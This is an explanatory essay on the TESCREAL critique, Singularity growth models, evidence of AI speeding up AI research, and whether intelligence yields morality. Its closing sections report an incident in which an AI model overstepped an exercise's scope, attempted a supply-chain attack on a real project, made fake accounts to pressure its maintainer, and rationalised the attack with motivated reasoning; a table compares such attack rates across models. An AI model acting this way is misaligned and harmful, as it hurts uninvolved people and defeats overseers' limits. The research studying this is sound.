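Gebru and Torres published their paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. In the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific job, but nobody can properly test an undefined system that is supposed to do everything. They therefore asked why so many organisations treat building artificial general intelligence as an obvious goal. Their answer, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, is that the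 values behind the goal go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

As evidence, Gebru and Torres note that the same people turn up in one ideology after another. Yudkowsky, for example, argued on the Extropians list, led the Singularitarians and founded the rationalist community. Their paper also cites shared funders, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. Hughes had already named Peter Thiel as the Singularity Institute's main backer and a major funder of anti-ageing research. Globaia links transhumanism to eugenics through Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name and was a leading figure in the Eugenics Society. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) reports that Gebru and Torres see in the bundle a second wave of eugenics, whose supporters would improve people through technology instead of selective breeding.

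The evidence about people and money is good, and much of it is undisputed, but the evidence about eugenics is uneven. Huxley connects eugenics with transhumanism. The idea of the Singularity, however, came from von Neumann, Good and Vinge, and Good's argument that machines could design better machines does not depend on any claim about human heredity. The link would be closer if the Singularitarians' idea of intelligence turned out to depend on the scale that eugenicists used to rank people. Showing this would require a close study of the Singularitarians' arguments as well as their intellectual origins.

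Transhumanists had already had to decide whether Nazis could belong to their movement. In 2000 Hughes revealed that a neo-Nazi site had joined a ring of linked transhumanist websites. The ring's owner would not expel the site but closed the ring, and the ring that replaced it banned racist sites. In February 2002 the World Transhumanist Association voted that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism. Yudkowsky argued that the Nazis had claimed to be superior already, whereas transhumanists knew they were ordinary and wanted to share improvements with everyone. Hughes agreed that most transhumanists opposed Nazism, but he thought a Nazi could also hold the basic idea of improving people through technology, because it had so little political content.

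### The reply that the label joins people who disagree

Ozy Brennan gives the fullest reply in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, written for *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan concedes a good deal. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence built with present knowledge would kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI may be the most beneficial invention in history and that delaying it will cause deaths. They can have this argument only because they agree that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to determine it.

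Brennan compares the movements grouped under the acronym TESCREAL to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections, free speech and equal laws, and would need the term "liberal democracy" to make sense of their quarrels. The acronym can similarly help an outsider. But Brennan says that Torres then treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, although an effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to enhance human beings.

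Brennan also points out that Torres, one of the bundle's leading critics, supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. Yudkowsky wants a halt as well. On the most important practical question about AI, Torres is therefore closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is.

Gebru sees people who want to hurry AI and people who fear it will cause extinction as part of a single secular religion that promises both utopia and apocalypse. Her theory is very hard to test, because both enthusiasm for AI and opposition to it count as evidence of the same faith, though it may describe the mood of the debate. Hughes called the Singularity a techno-Rapture in 2002, but he and Eli Sennesh have since criticized the acronym TESCREAL as a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles.

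### The critics in 2025 and 2026

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, criticised many of the same people in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that technology billionaires hold an ideology of technological salvation that reduces every problem to one technology can solve, suits companies that need endless growth, and promises escape from death and every other limit. He also disputes the technical claims, arguing, for instance, that exponential trends always run into physical limits and that Mars is a terrible place to live.

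This is much nearer to what Yudkowsky asked of Hughes. But the objection to exponential trends counts mainly against Kurzweil, because someone can expect a greater-than-human mind and still believe Moore's law will end. The objections to Mars don't affect Kurzweil's or Yudkowsky's case for the Singularity.

Two academic papers from 2025 group people by their beliefs instead of their social circles. *Making AI Inevitable* studies experts who think human-level AI is coming and will transform the world. They disagree about when it will arrive and whether it will be good, but the paper finds that they share assumptions about the direction of history, which it traces to the Singularitarians. It dates the Singularitarians' rise as a self-conscious movement to the 1980s and 1990s and connects it with trends in computer hardware. Those dates are too early for the group that took the name around 2000,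 and the argument from hardware trends was more Kurzweil's than theirs.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) defines its doctrine more exactly, as the belief that technology drives social change and solves problems better than anything else can. It lists transhumanism as one expression of the doctrine but says that longtermism can either support it or provide reasons to criticise it. This definition has an advantage over the acronym because an analyst can use it to say that someone no longer holds the doctrine. Yudkowsky came close to the doctrine in 2000, when he wanted superintelligence as fast as possible and opposed banning any technology, but he was no longer close to it in 2025, when he wanted governments to stop the leading AI companies.

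The argument over the acronym continued in May 2026, when the philosopher Seth Lazar called the term highly polemical and said it ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

### Shared people and shared claims

Much of this dispute confuses whether the groups share people and history with whether they make the same claims. The first question can be answered from mailing lists, which show who argued with whom, and from board and grant records, which show who ran and paid for what. For transhumanists, Extropians and Singularitarians the answer is clearly yes, but the same records also show divisions. Hughes reports that in 2009 libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned together to take over the World Transhumanist Association's board from its left wing, which they would not have needed to do if the movement had been united.

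A survey could test whether Singularitarianism and transhumanism make the same claims by asking people separately whether they expect greater-than-human intelligence this century, whether they want it soon, and whether humans should enhance themselves. If nearly everyone who accepted one belief also accepted the others, the beliefs would form a real ideology, but if many people accepted some and rejected others, what connects them would be mainly a social network. The existing surveys are old and loosely worded, but the finding that only a minority of transhumanists expected a Singularity by 2050 suggests a network.

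In 2007 Hughes expected greater-than-human AI within fifty years and wanted people to enhance themselves, which made him a transhumanist who believed in the Singularity in the loosest sense. But he did not want to hurry it, and he proposed that governments and security firms develop ways to detect and counter dangerous machine minds. Refuting the case for rushing to superintelligence would therefore not answer his views, nor would showing that human enhancement is unjust answer someone who only fears AI.

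Critics therefore have good reason to treat the movements together when they write about money and influence, and to separate them when they judge whether the ideas are true. For example, Gebru and Torres object that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety. That objection applies to any company building such a system, whatever its founders believe about eugenics, immortality or the Singularity.

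## Whether smarter minds change the pace of technology

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expected machines to take over research. Kurzweil thought technology would then keep accelerating along the same curve, while Yudkowsky thought it would depart from that curve. If Kurzweil is right, the pace of technology doesn't depend on what kind of mind produces it, and defining the Singularity as accelerating technology leaves out little. If Yudkowsky is right, the curve holds only while research is done by the same kind of mind, so it is better to define the Singularity by intelligence.

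A middle position is that smarter minds might shorten the doubling time of progress once, say from two years to one, after which it would stay constant. That would show that minds affect the pace, but Good's intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner.

### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil gave the mathematics behind his view in the 2002 exchange between More and Kurzweil. He used two main quantities: V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these mean that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself:

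dW/dt = kW

Here dW/dt is how much W grows per year, and k is a constant. This is the equation for compound interest. Its solution is an exponential, so W and V both double at regular intervals.

In Kurzweil's data, the doubling time shrank, so he added a third quantity, spending on computers, which grows exponentially on its own. This produces a double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially. In the formula he fitted to twentieth-century data, computing power per dollar doubles about every four years in 1900, every fourteen months in 2000 and every eight months in 2045, but it remains finite at every date.

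The doubtful assumption is that knowledge (W) grows at a rate proportional to computing power (V). This treats computing power as the source of new knowledge even in the years when people made the discoveries, so the equation stays the same when machines take over the research.

### Researchers who speed up with their computers

Suppose instead that human researchers, who think at a constant speed, double computing power every two years, and that AI researchers then replace them. The AIs run on the computers they design, so when the computers become twice as fast, the AIs do two years of thinking in one. Knowledge still grows by the same percentage for each year of thinking, but the number of those years that fit into a calendar year is now proportional to W. The growth of W therefore depends on W twice over, and is proportional to its square. The solution is

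W(t) = W₀/(1 − kt)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and k is the growth rate at the start.

If k = 0.25 per year, 1 − kt falls to a half after two years, so W doubles. W reaches four times its starting value after three years and eight times after three and a half. Successive doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, which is the half-serious series in the letter that Yudkowsky reposted as *What is the Singularity?*. All the doublings together take four years, at which point W is infinite. If W had kept doubling every two years, it would only have quadrupled in that time.

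The exponential and this curve are two cases of a general rule. If growth is proportional to W to the power p, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. When p is greater than 1, the doublings get shorter and W reaches infinity at a finite date. When p is 1 or less, it never does. In this table the first doubling always takes two years:

| p | Length of the first three doublings, in years | W after four years | Long run |
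|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 2.8, 4 | 3.3 times the start | Growth continues, but each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 4 times | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 2, 1.9, 1.7 | 4.2 times | Infinite after about 30 years |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 | Infinite | Infinite after 4 years |

After four years, W is between 3.3 and 4.2 times its starting value whether p is 0.5, 1 or 1.1. Only with p at 1.1 does W reach infinity in a finite time, but someone with rough data from those four years could easily fail to tell the three cases apart.

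### Kurzweil and Moravec

Kurzweil had shown his equations to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who replied in February 1999 that they were too pessimistic. Moravec pointed out that the effects of independent innovations multiply. If a better algorithm halves the computation a task needs, a better chip layout doubles what the same components can do, and a better circuit fits twice as many components into the same space, the three give an eightfold gain. He therefore suggested that computing power grows exponentially with knowledge. In that case, V follows the same kind of curve as W in the worked example and becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil noted that part of this curve could be mistaken for an exponential.

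The two men eventually agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic and Kurzweil's too pessimistic. Moravec conceded that new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and that searching a larger body of knowledge may take more computing. They then looked for the weakest assumption that still led to infinity. Moravec placed it somewhere between V = W and V = W², a region he found hard to analyse. For simple powers of W, however, any exponent above 1 is enough.

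Kurzweil derived V = W² differently. If the resources people devote to computing also grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. With a small constant added to get growth started, the solution is W = tan(t), which goes to infinity as t approaches π/2. The extra factor of W comes from having more computers, so nobody in this version has to think faster or better. Growth towards infinity can therefore come from more spending as well as from smarter minds, and we can't tell which is responsible from the shape of the curve alone.

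Kurzweil concluded that whether the Singularity is a "wall", with infinite change, or a "surge" depends on "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". He found a wall difficult to imagine, so he kept to the surge and assumed that the formulas stop holding just short of infinity. They surely do stop holding somewhere, but p could be above 1 for a long time before that, and progress would be faster than exponential throughout.

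### Delays, limits and diminishing returns

In the years after the letter, the question became how much an improved mind can improve the next one. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, a rate this slow only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 without the late ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, so the speed of a feedback loop depends on its delays as well as on how much each step adds to the next.

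AI research has long delays. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that training a leading AI model takes about three months. Getting new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. In the worked example, the fourth doubling already takes three months. If every doubling needs a new training run, and the runs can't get shorter, later doublings will also take three months. Growth then becomes exponential again, but at sixteenfold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold under the human researchers.

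Physical limits also rule out infinite growth, but they still allow much faster progress. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that better software alone could make computing about ten trillion times more effective before reaching those limits. That is about 43 doublings, which would take 86 years at one every two years, or thirteen and a half years on the worked example's schedule with a three-month minimum.

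Diminishing returns are a more serious obstacle, because they could keep p below 1 from the beginning. Yudkowsky called this case an "intelligence fizzle". For many problems in computer science, each further step in performance takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. If self-improvement worked the same way, an AI would use each gain to make a smaller one and soon level off.

His main argument against a fizzle was that evolution did not need ten times as long for each new step in the hominid brain. He also used the Institute's point that no human invention has yet improved the brain itself, so the growth curves of human history may be a poor guide to a mind that can improve its own workings. The second point is better, because he admitted that his version of the first was "incredibly oversimplified", and what was hard for evolution need not be hard for an engineer.

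Davidson and colleagues use data on AI research to examine how many times output doubles when research input doubles. If it doubles more than once, the next round has more than twice the labour and finishes sooner, which means that p exceeds 1. For AI software they cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers both slowing and accelerating progress. They put the chance that software improvements alone would keep accelerating at about 50 per cent. This rises to about 90 per cent if AI also designs the chips and robots build the factories, since robots can build more robots. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

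In 2002, Max More told Kurzweil that the slower parts of technology would hold back the faster ones, and gave the slow improvement of programming tools as an example. Kurzweil agreed that software lagged, estimating that programmers' productivity doubled only every six years or so. But he answered that some people still plough with oxen and this has not slowed down Intel. Chip design doesn't depend on oxen, but anything that AI research does depend on, such as computing time for experiments, can still slow it down.

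### What the AI companies' own research shows

For most of this dispute, nobody could test whether smarter minds change the pace of technology, because no AI did enough research to affect that pace. By 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI relied heavily on AI, and there was evidence from both companies about the effect.

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests. Scores on the index had risen 1.9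 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

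The cause of the speed-up matters as much as its size to the dispute between Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is too high, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the model he uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become this much more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, and that AI's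 own share then falls below half. But on his account the company buys the extra computing power because AI has made its researchers more productive, so AI would still have indirectly caused part of what he subtracts.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so doubling the overall pace means improving software perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, labour has to multiply by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thinks the increase in labour may by now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

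If Cotra is right, the series in Yudkowsky's letter was much too steep. It was based on the assumption that researchers who think twice as fast make progress twice as fast, whereas at Anthropic a tenfold increase may have only doubled the pace. But p could still be 1 or higher, since a modest gain in an AI's ability might produce a very large gain in the research it can do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, mostly measured the research work, tracking how much OpenAI's researchers used AI agents, how they spent their time, how much code they changed and how many experiments they ran, along with scores on a capabilities index. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs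 but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding for inference (running finished models).

These figures show that AI does a large share of some research tasks, but not how much faster research as a whole is going, because people and computers still have to do the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that overall progress will probably not keep up with the company's measures of activity, since AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

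AI could be making a difference to a company even if the company's progress stayed perfectly steady. If new ideas are getting harder to find, the company may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. Machines would then be enabling the trend to continue, as Kurzweil said they would.

### Why one faster year does not settle the exponent

Suppose that knowledge doubles in two years and then doubles again in one. The worked example with p = 2 fits this exactly, and so does a single shift from one exponential to a steeper one. They differ only in what happens next, because the following doubling takes six months in the worked example and another year after a single shift. METR's main figure compares one recent period with one earlier period, so it can't distinguish between them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone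 who looked only at publicly released models could still argue for one sudden jump in an otherwise steady trend. He thinks the data on unreleased models rule this out.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links and asks what METR's findings imply for each:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** This link now looks much stronger to him, because labour grew a great deal while the index rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress.
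- **From more labour to more research.** Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, so a shortage of computing power does not block all gains. It might still cap them at several times today's pace.
- **From more research to better AI.** This looks a bit stronger, since some of the recent progress seems to have come more easily than he expected.

He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that "It could still go either way." Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, are more confident. They all now forecast that 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on such AIs alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. METR supports their forecast in that it saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next twelve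 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

The evidence does count against a curve that does not depend on who does the research. In Kurzweil's formula, the growth rate of computing power per dollar already rises, but it takes about 57 years to double. METR found that the rate of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled from one period to the next, and judged that AI was the main reason it was still so high.

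However, the two measures cover different things. The price of computing could stay on Kurzweil's curve while AI software improved faster, and METR's result does not cover medicine or energy. Technology in general could also speed up without smarter minds. Yudkowsky cites a model by Robin Hanson in which computer copies of ordinary human brains make the whole economy double in months, though none of the copies is smarter than a person.

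Testing whether p exceeds 1 in AI research would require keeping staff numbers and computing power fixed over several equal steps of improvement, and checking whether each step took less time than the one before. No company is likely to keep its computing power fixed for that long, so researchers will probably have to estimate the answer from models like Tadepalli's.

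## Whether greater intelligence brings better morals

A mind that does better research does not necessarily have better goals. If intelligence does bring benevolence, creating greater-than-human intelligence would also produce better morals, and it hardly matters whether we define the Singularity by intelligence or by morality. If it doesn't, people have to work for the two separately, as Yudkowsky came to believe.

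### Three premises

The argument that intelligent minds will converge on good conduct has three premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A better reasoner finds more of these truths.
3. Finding a moral truth moves a mind to act on it.

If all three are true, a mind far more intelligent than ours should behave far better than we do.

The first premise is controversial, but it fits how most of us talk. We say slaveholders were wrong, not just that our tastes differ from theirs. The second is plausible if the first is true, because many moral mistakes come from false beliefs or inconsistency. Slaveholders often defended slavery with false claims about the people they enslaved, and a better reasoner would be less likely to believe such claims.

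But the third premise matters most. If the first is false, a superintelligence that happens to care about people would still treat us well. If the second is false, and greater intelligence gives no special insight into morality, a superintelligence that wanted to do right could still learn from what people have written on the subject. If the third is false, however, it could know every moral truth and ignore them all.

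The third premise also has to be stronger than it looks. Some people believe that eating meat is wrong and eat it anyway. Their belief may make them feel guilty or eat less meat, but habit and appetite have a stronger effect. So moral truths would have to outweigh everything else a superintelligence wants, not just influence it.

Even then, a moral superintelligence might not be kind to us, as Yudkowsky recognised in 1998. Someone who relies on convergence for safety therefore needs a fourth premise, that the moral truths protect human lives.

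### Whether reason alone can motivate

The philosopher David Chalmers connected this question to an old dispute in his 2010 article on the Singularity. David Hume thought that reason tells us how to get what we want but cannot by itself make us want anything. If he was right, a mind's values are independent of its intelligence, and the people who build it have to attend to its values as well as its intelligence. Immanuel Kant thought that morality comes from reason itself, so a fully rational being would have moral motives. If Kant was right, an explosion of intelligence might also bring an explosion of morality.

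An anthropologist can learn the rules of a blood feud well enough to predict which insults will lead to a killing, without wanting to kill anyone herself. Hume's followers think that all moral knowledge is like this, and that it motivates people only when combined with a desire. A Kantian would answer that the anthropologist has learned only what other people believe they must do. On the Kantian view, if she recognized that she herself ought to do something, she would have a reason to do it, and rational people respond to reasons.

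Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and even if Kant was right, that would not be enough to establish moral convergence. His claim concerns rationality in a demanding sense, which includes acting only on principles that everyone could follow. AI researchers are trying to build intelligence in the sense of an ability to predict, plan and solve problems. Someone who expects convergence on Kantian grounds also has to show that a mind with enough of that ability will become rational in Kant's sense.

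### Hall's virtuous machines

J. Storrs Hall thinks that people became morally better as they became smarter, and that AIs could go further in the same direction. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, he argues that lying, cheating and stealing benefit you only in the short run, and that the smarter you are, the more likely you are to see this and behave accordingly. His argument does not depend on the existence of moral truths.

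His evidence comes from individuals and from nations. Criminality has a strong negative correlation with IQ, and nearly all career criminals are poor and below average in intelligence. Countries where the rule of law has broken down are poor too. In the World Bank figures he cites, total wealth per person is $439,063 in high-income countries and $7,532 in low-income ones. About 80 per cent of the rich countries' wealth is intangible. Roughly half of that is people's education and skills, and the rest is the value of their institutions.

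Hall also thinks AIs could have several moral advantages over us. Children start out selfish, because evolution prepares them for the worst conditions they might face, but designers could make an AI start out nice and learn selfishness only if it had to. An AI that expects to live indefinitely has reason to care about the distant future, and it can't count on dying before anyone discovers its crimes. Designers could also leave out the human tendency to obey authority against conscience. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, ordinary people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because a scientist told them to.

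This argument avoids the problem with the third premise because it relies on a motive the AI already has. An AI that wants anything has a reason to be honest if honesty helps it get what it wants, but that reason lasts only as long as honesty helps.

Hall supports the claim that cooperation will be beneficial with an example from economics. You can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you give him twelve widgets for all eight. You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe ends up with twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. Both of you gain, even though you make both goods faster than Joe does.

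The example compares trading with Joe to leaving him alone. It leaves out the option of taking Joe's workshop, which would be worth far more to you than to him, since you could make at least four times as much in it. People usually don't do this, because they have scruples or fear the police. A superintelligence without scruples would refrain only if it had reason to fear the consequences.

Hall discusses this difficulty under the heading "The Bad News". AIs could differ in ability much more than humans do, and an early lead could bring a larger share of resources, which might remove the pressure to return favours. He adds that any goal gives a mind a kind of self-interest. If two AIs both want to do good but disagree about how, each will prefer to control a resource itself. He also expects corporate AIs to be aggressive and selfish, and military ones to have different but equally disturbing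 motives.

His evidence about humans is weaker than it looks. Poverty could explain much of the link between low IQ and crime, and career criminals clever enough to avoid arrest rarely appear in the statistics. The World Bank figures show the value of schools and courts, not of better brains. If the human brain has stayed the same for centuries, as the Singularity Institute argued, moral progress over that time must have come from something other than better brains, so an AI with a better mind would not necessarily make similar progress.

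Hall thinks intelligence is not enough without a conscience, by which he means both inborn moral machinery and an ethic learned from a culture. He calls an AI that lacks one "a superhuman psychopath". He thought somebody would almost certainly build such an AI. He claims that if people give AIs a morality like ours at the start, and cooperation continues to benefit them, intelligence will help keep that morality stable. This claim is much more modest than convergence, and more plausible.

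### Park benches and the orthogonality thesis

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could plausibly have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. He thought it was a mistake to expect a sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and choose a worthier goal, because the tendency to do so was at most a law of human psychology, and possibly not even that.

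Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this remark into the orthogonality thesis. He pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, on which nearly every point represents a possible mind. A final goal is something a mind wants for its own sake. An extremely intelligent mind might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

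He acknowledged that a very simple mind may not be able to hold very complicated goals, because they take memory, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and made no claim about rationality in any richer sense.

To explain the last caveat, Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he does not care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but pointed out that the man could still be excellent at planning, and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

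If Hume was right about motivation, the thesis has an easy defence, because no belief about what is good can make a mind want anything. But Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

- A mind could have desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs moved it to do.
- A mind could become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
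- Engineers could build a mind so alien that it had nothing like our beliefs and desires.

The first possibility is the most convincing, because people are often like this. The second is harder to accept for a superintelligence, which by definition far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, including moral philosophy. It would be odd if a mind that surpassed us in physics, economics and psychology could not follow an argument about slavery. The third may be possible, but nobody knows whether such a mind could do everything that ours can.

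The thesis is easy to defend partly because Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a thin sense, to mean skill at planning. A Kantian can accept that a brilliant planner might want only park benches, and still hold that such a planner isn't fully rational. But a planner powerful enough to cover the Earth with park benches could do so whether or not we call it rational. Bostrom's definition is therefore reasonable, since skill at planning is what matters to anyone who has to live with a superintelligence.

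### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. Some people conclude from it that a superintelligence will probably be hostile or indifferent, since kindness to humans is only one of countless possible goals, but that would follow only if developers picked goals at random.

Bostrom instead names three sources of evidence about what a superintelligence would want. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it the goals they intended. If they copied a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. And some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and keeping its present goals, would help with almost any final goal, so we can expect them even in a mind we know little about. This last point resembles Hall's observation about self-interest. It worries people who expect goals to be diverse,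 because a mind could resist being switched off without hating us.

Bostrom also became less confident that designers could give a superintelligence their own values. In 1998 he wrote that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. In a 2012 footnote he warned that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal that respects humans, even for people who know how to build the intelligence. He thought simple goals like counting sand would be easier to install than human ones.

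Large language models, the kind of AI that companies now build, complicate this last prediction. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they acquire a great deal of human morality. This method is unlikely to produce a sand-counter. But this isn't evidence for convergence, because the morality comes from the writing and not from the intelligence. The writing also includes bad examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's Claude models learned some of their expectations about how an AI behaves from science fiction, in which AIs often behave badly.

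### What an AI model knows and what it does

Researchers can now partly test the third premise by asking an AI model whether an act is wrong and then seeing whether it commits the act. An accident in July 2026 gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, a reason to do this with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model.

UK AISI set Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connection on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst result, in which the model attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious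 code in software that other people use). It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had no part in the exercise, into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

During the attack, the model had called the maintainer a "persona", as if they were part of the exercise, so it may have made an honest mistake about the facts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in simulations. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they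 asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack just as often as before, and with all sixteen additions it did so in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 samples.

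An order therefore changed the model's behavior far more than knowing about the harm did. Hall hoped that designers would build AIs without our deference to authority, but here the model's deference prevented most of the attacks that its conscience had failed to prevent.

In many attacks, the models never reasoned explicitly about harm. Such reasoning appeared in 11 to 57 per cent of attack runs, depending on the model. This does not fit the simplest picture, in which a model knows that an act is wrong and does it anyway. When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the maintainer was real, it often concluded, for bad reasons, that he or she wasn't. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

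Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid justification. Every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of finishing the task. Mythos 5 produced more of these justifications than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them.

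This is a problem for the second premise as well as the third. A better reasoner is better at finding the truth if it wants to, but it may also be better at finding excuses. Anthropic saw the same pattern in separate incidents where Claude models, narrowly pursuing a task, disregarded or misread evidence that they were on the real internet and took harmful actions.

Other companies' models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven models the researchers tested this way often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

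### More and less capable models compared

If intelligence brought better conduct, more capable models should behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also examined the reasons the models gave for not doing so.

| Model | Company | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
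|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
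| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |

Attacks became more common as ability increased among the OpenAI models and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, but Anthropic's later models attacked very rarely. Overall, attacks did not consistently rise or fall with ability, and the results at the two ends of the range are hard to interpret, for different reasons.

Less capable models can seem more moral than they are. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so some of the increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra may reflect greater ability to carry out an attack rather than worse motives.

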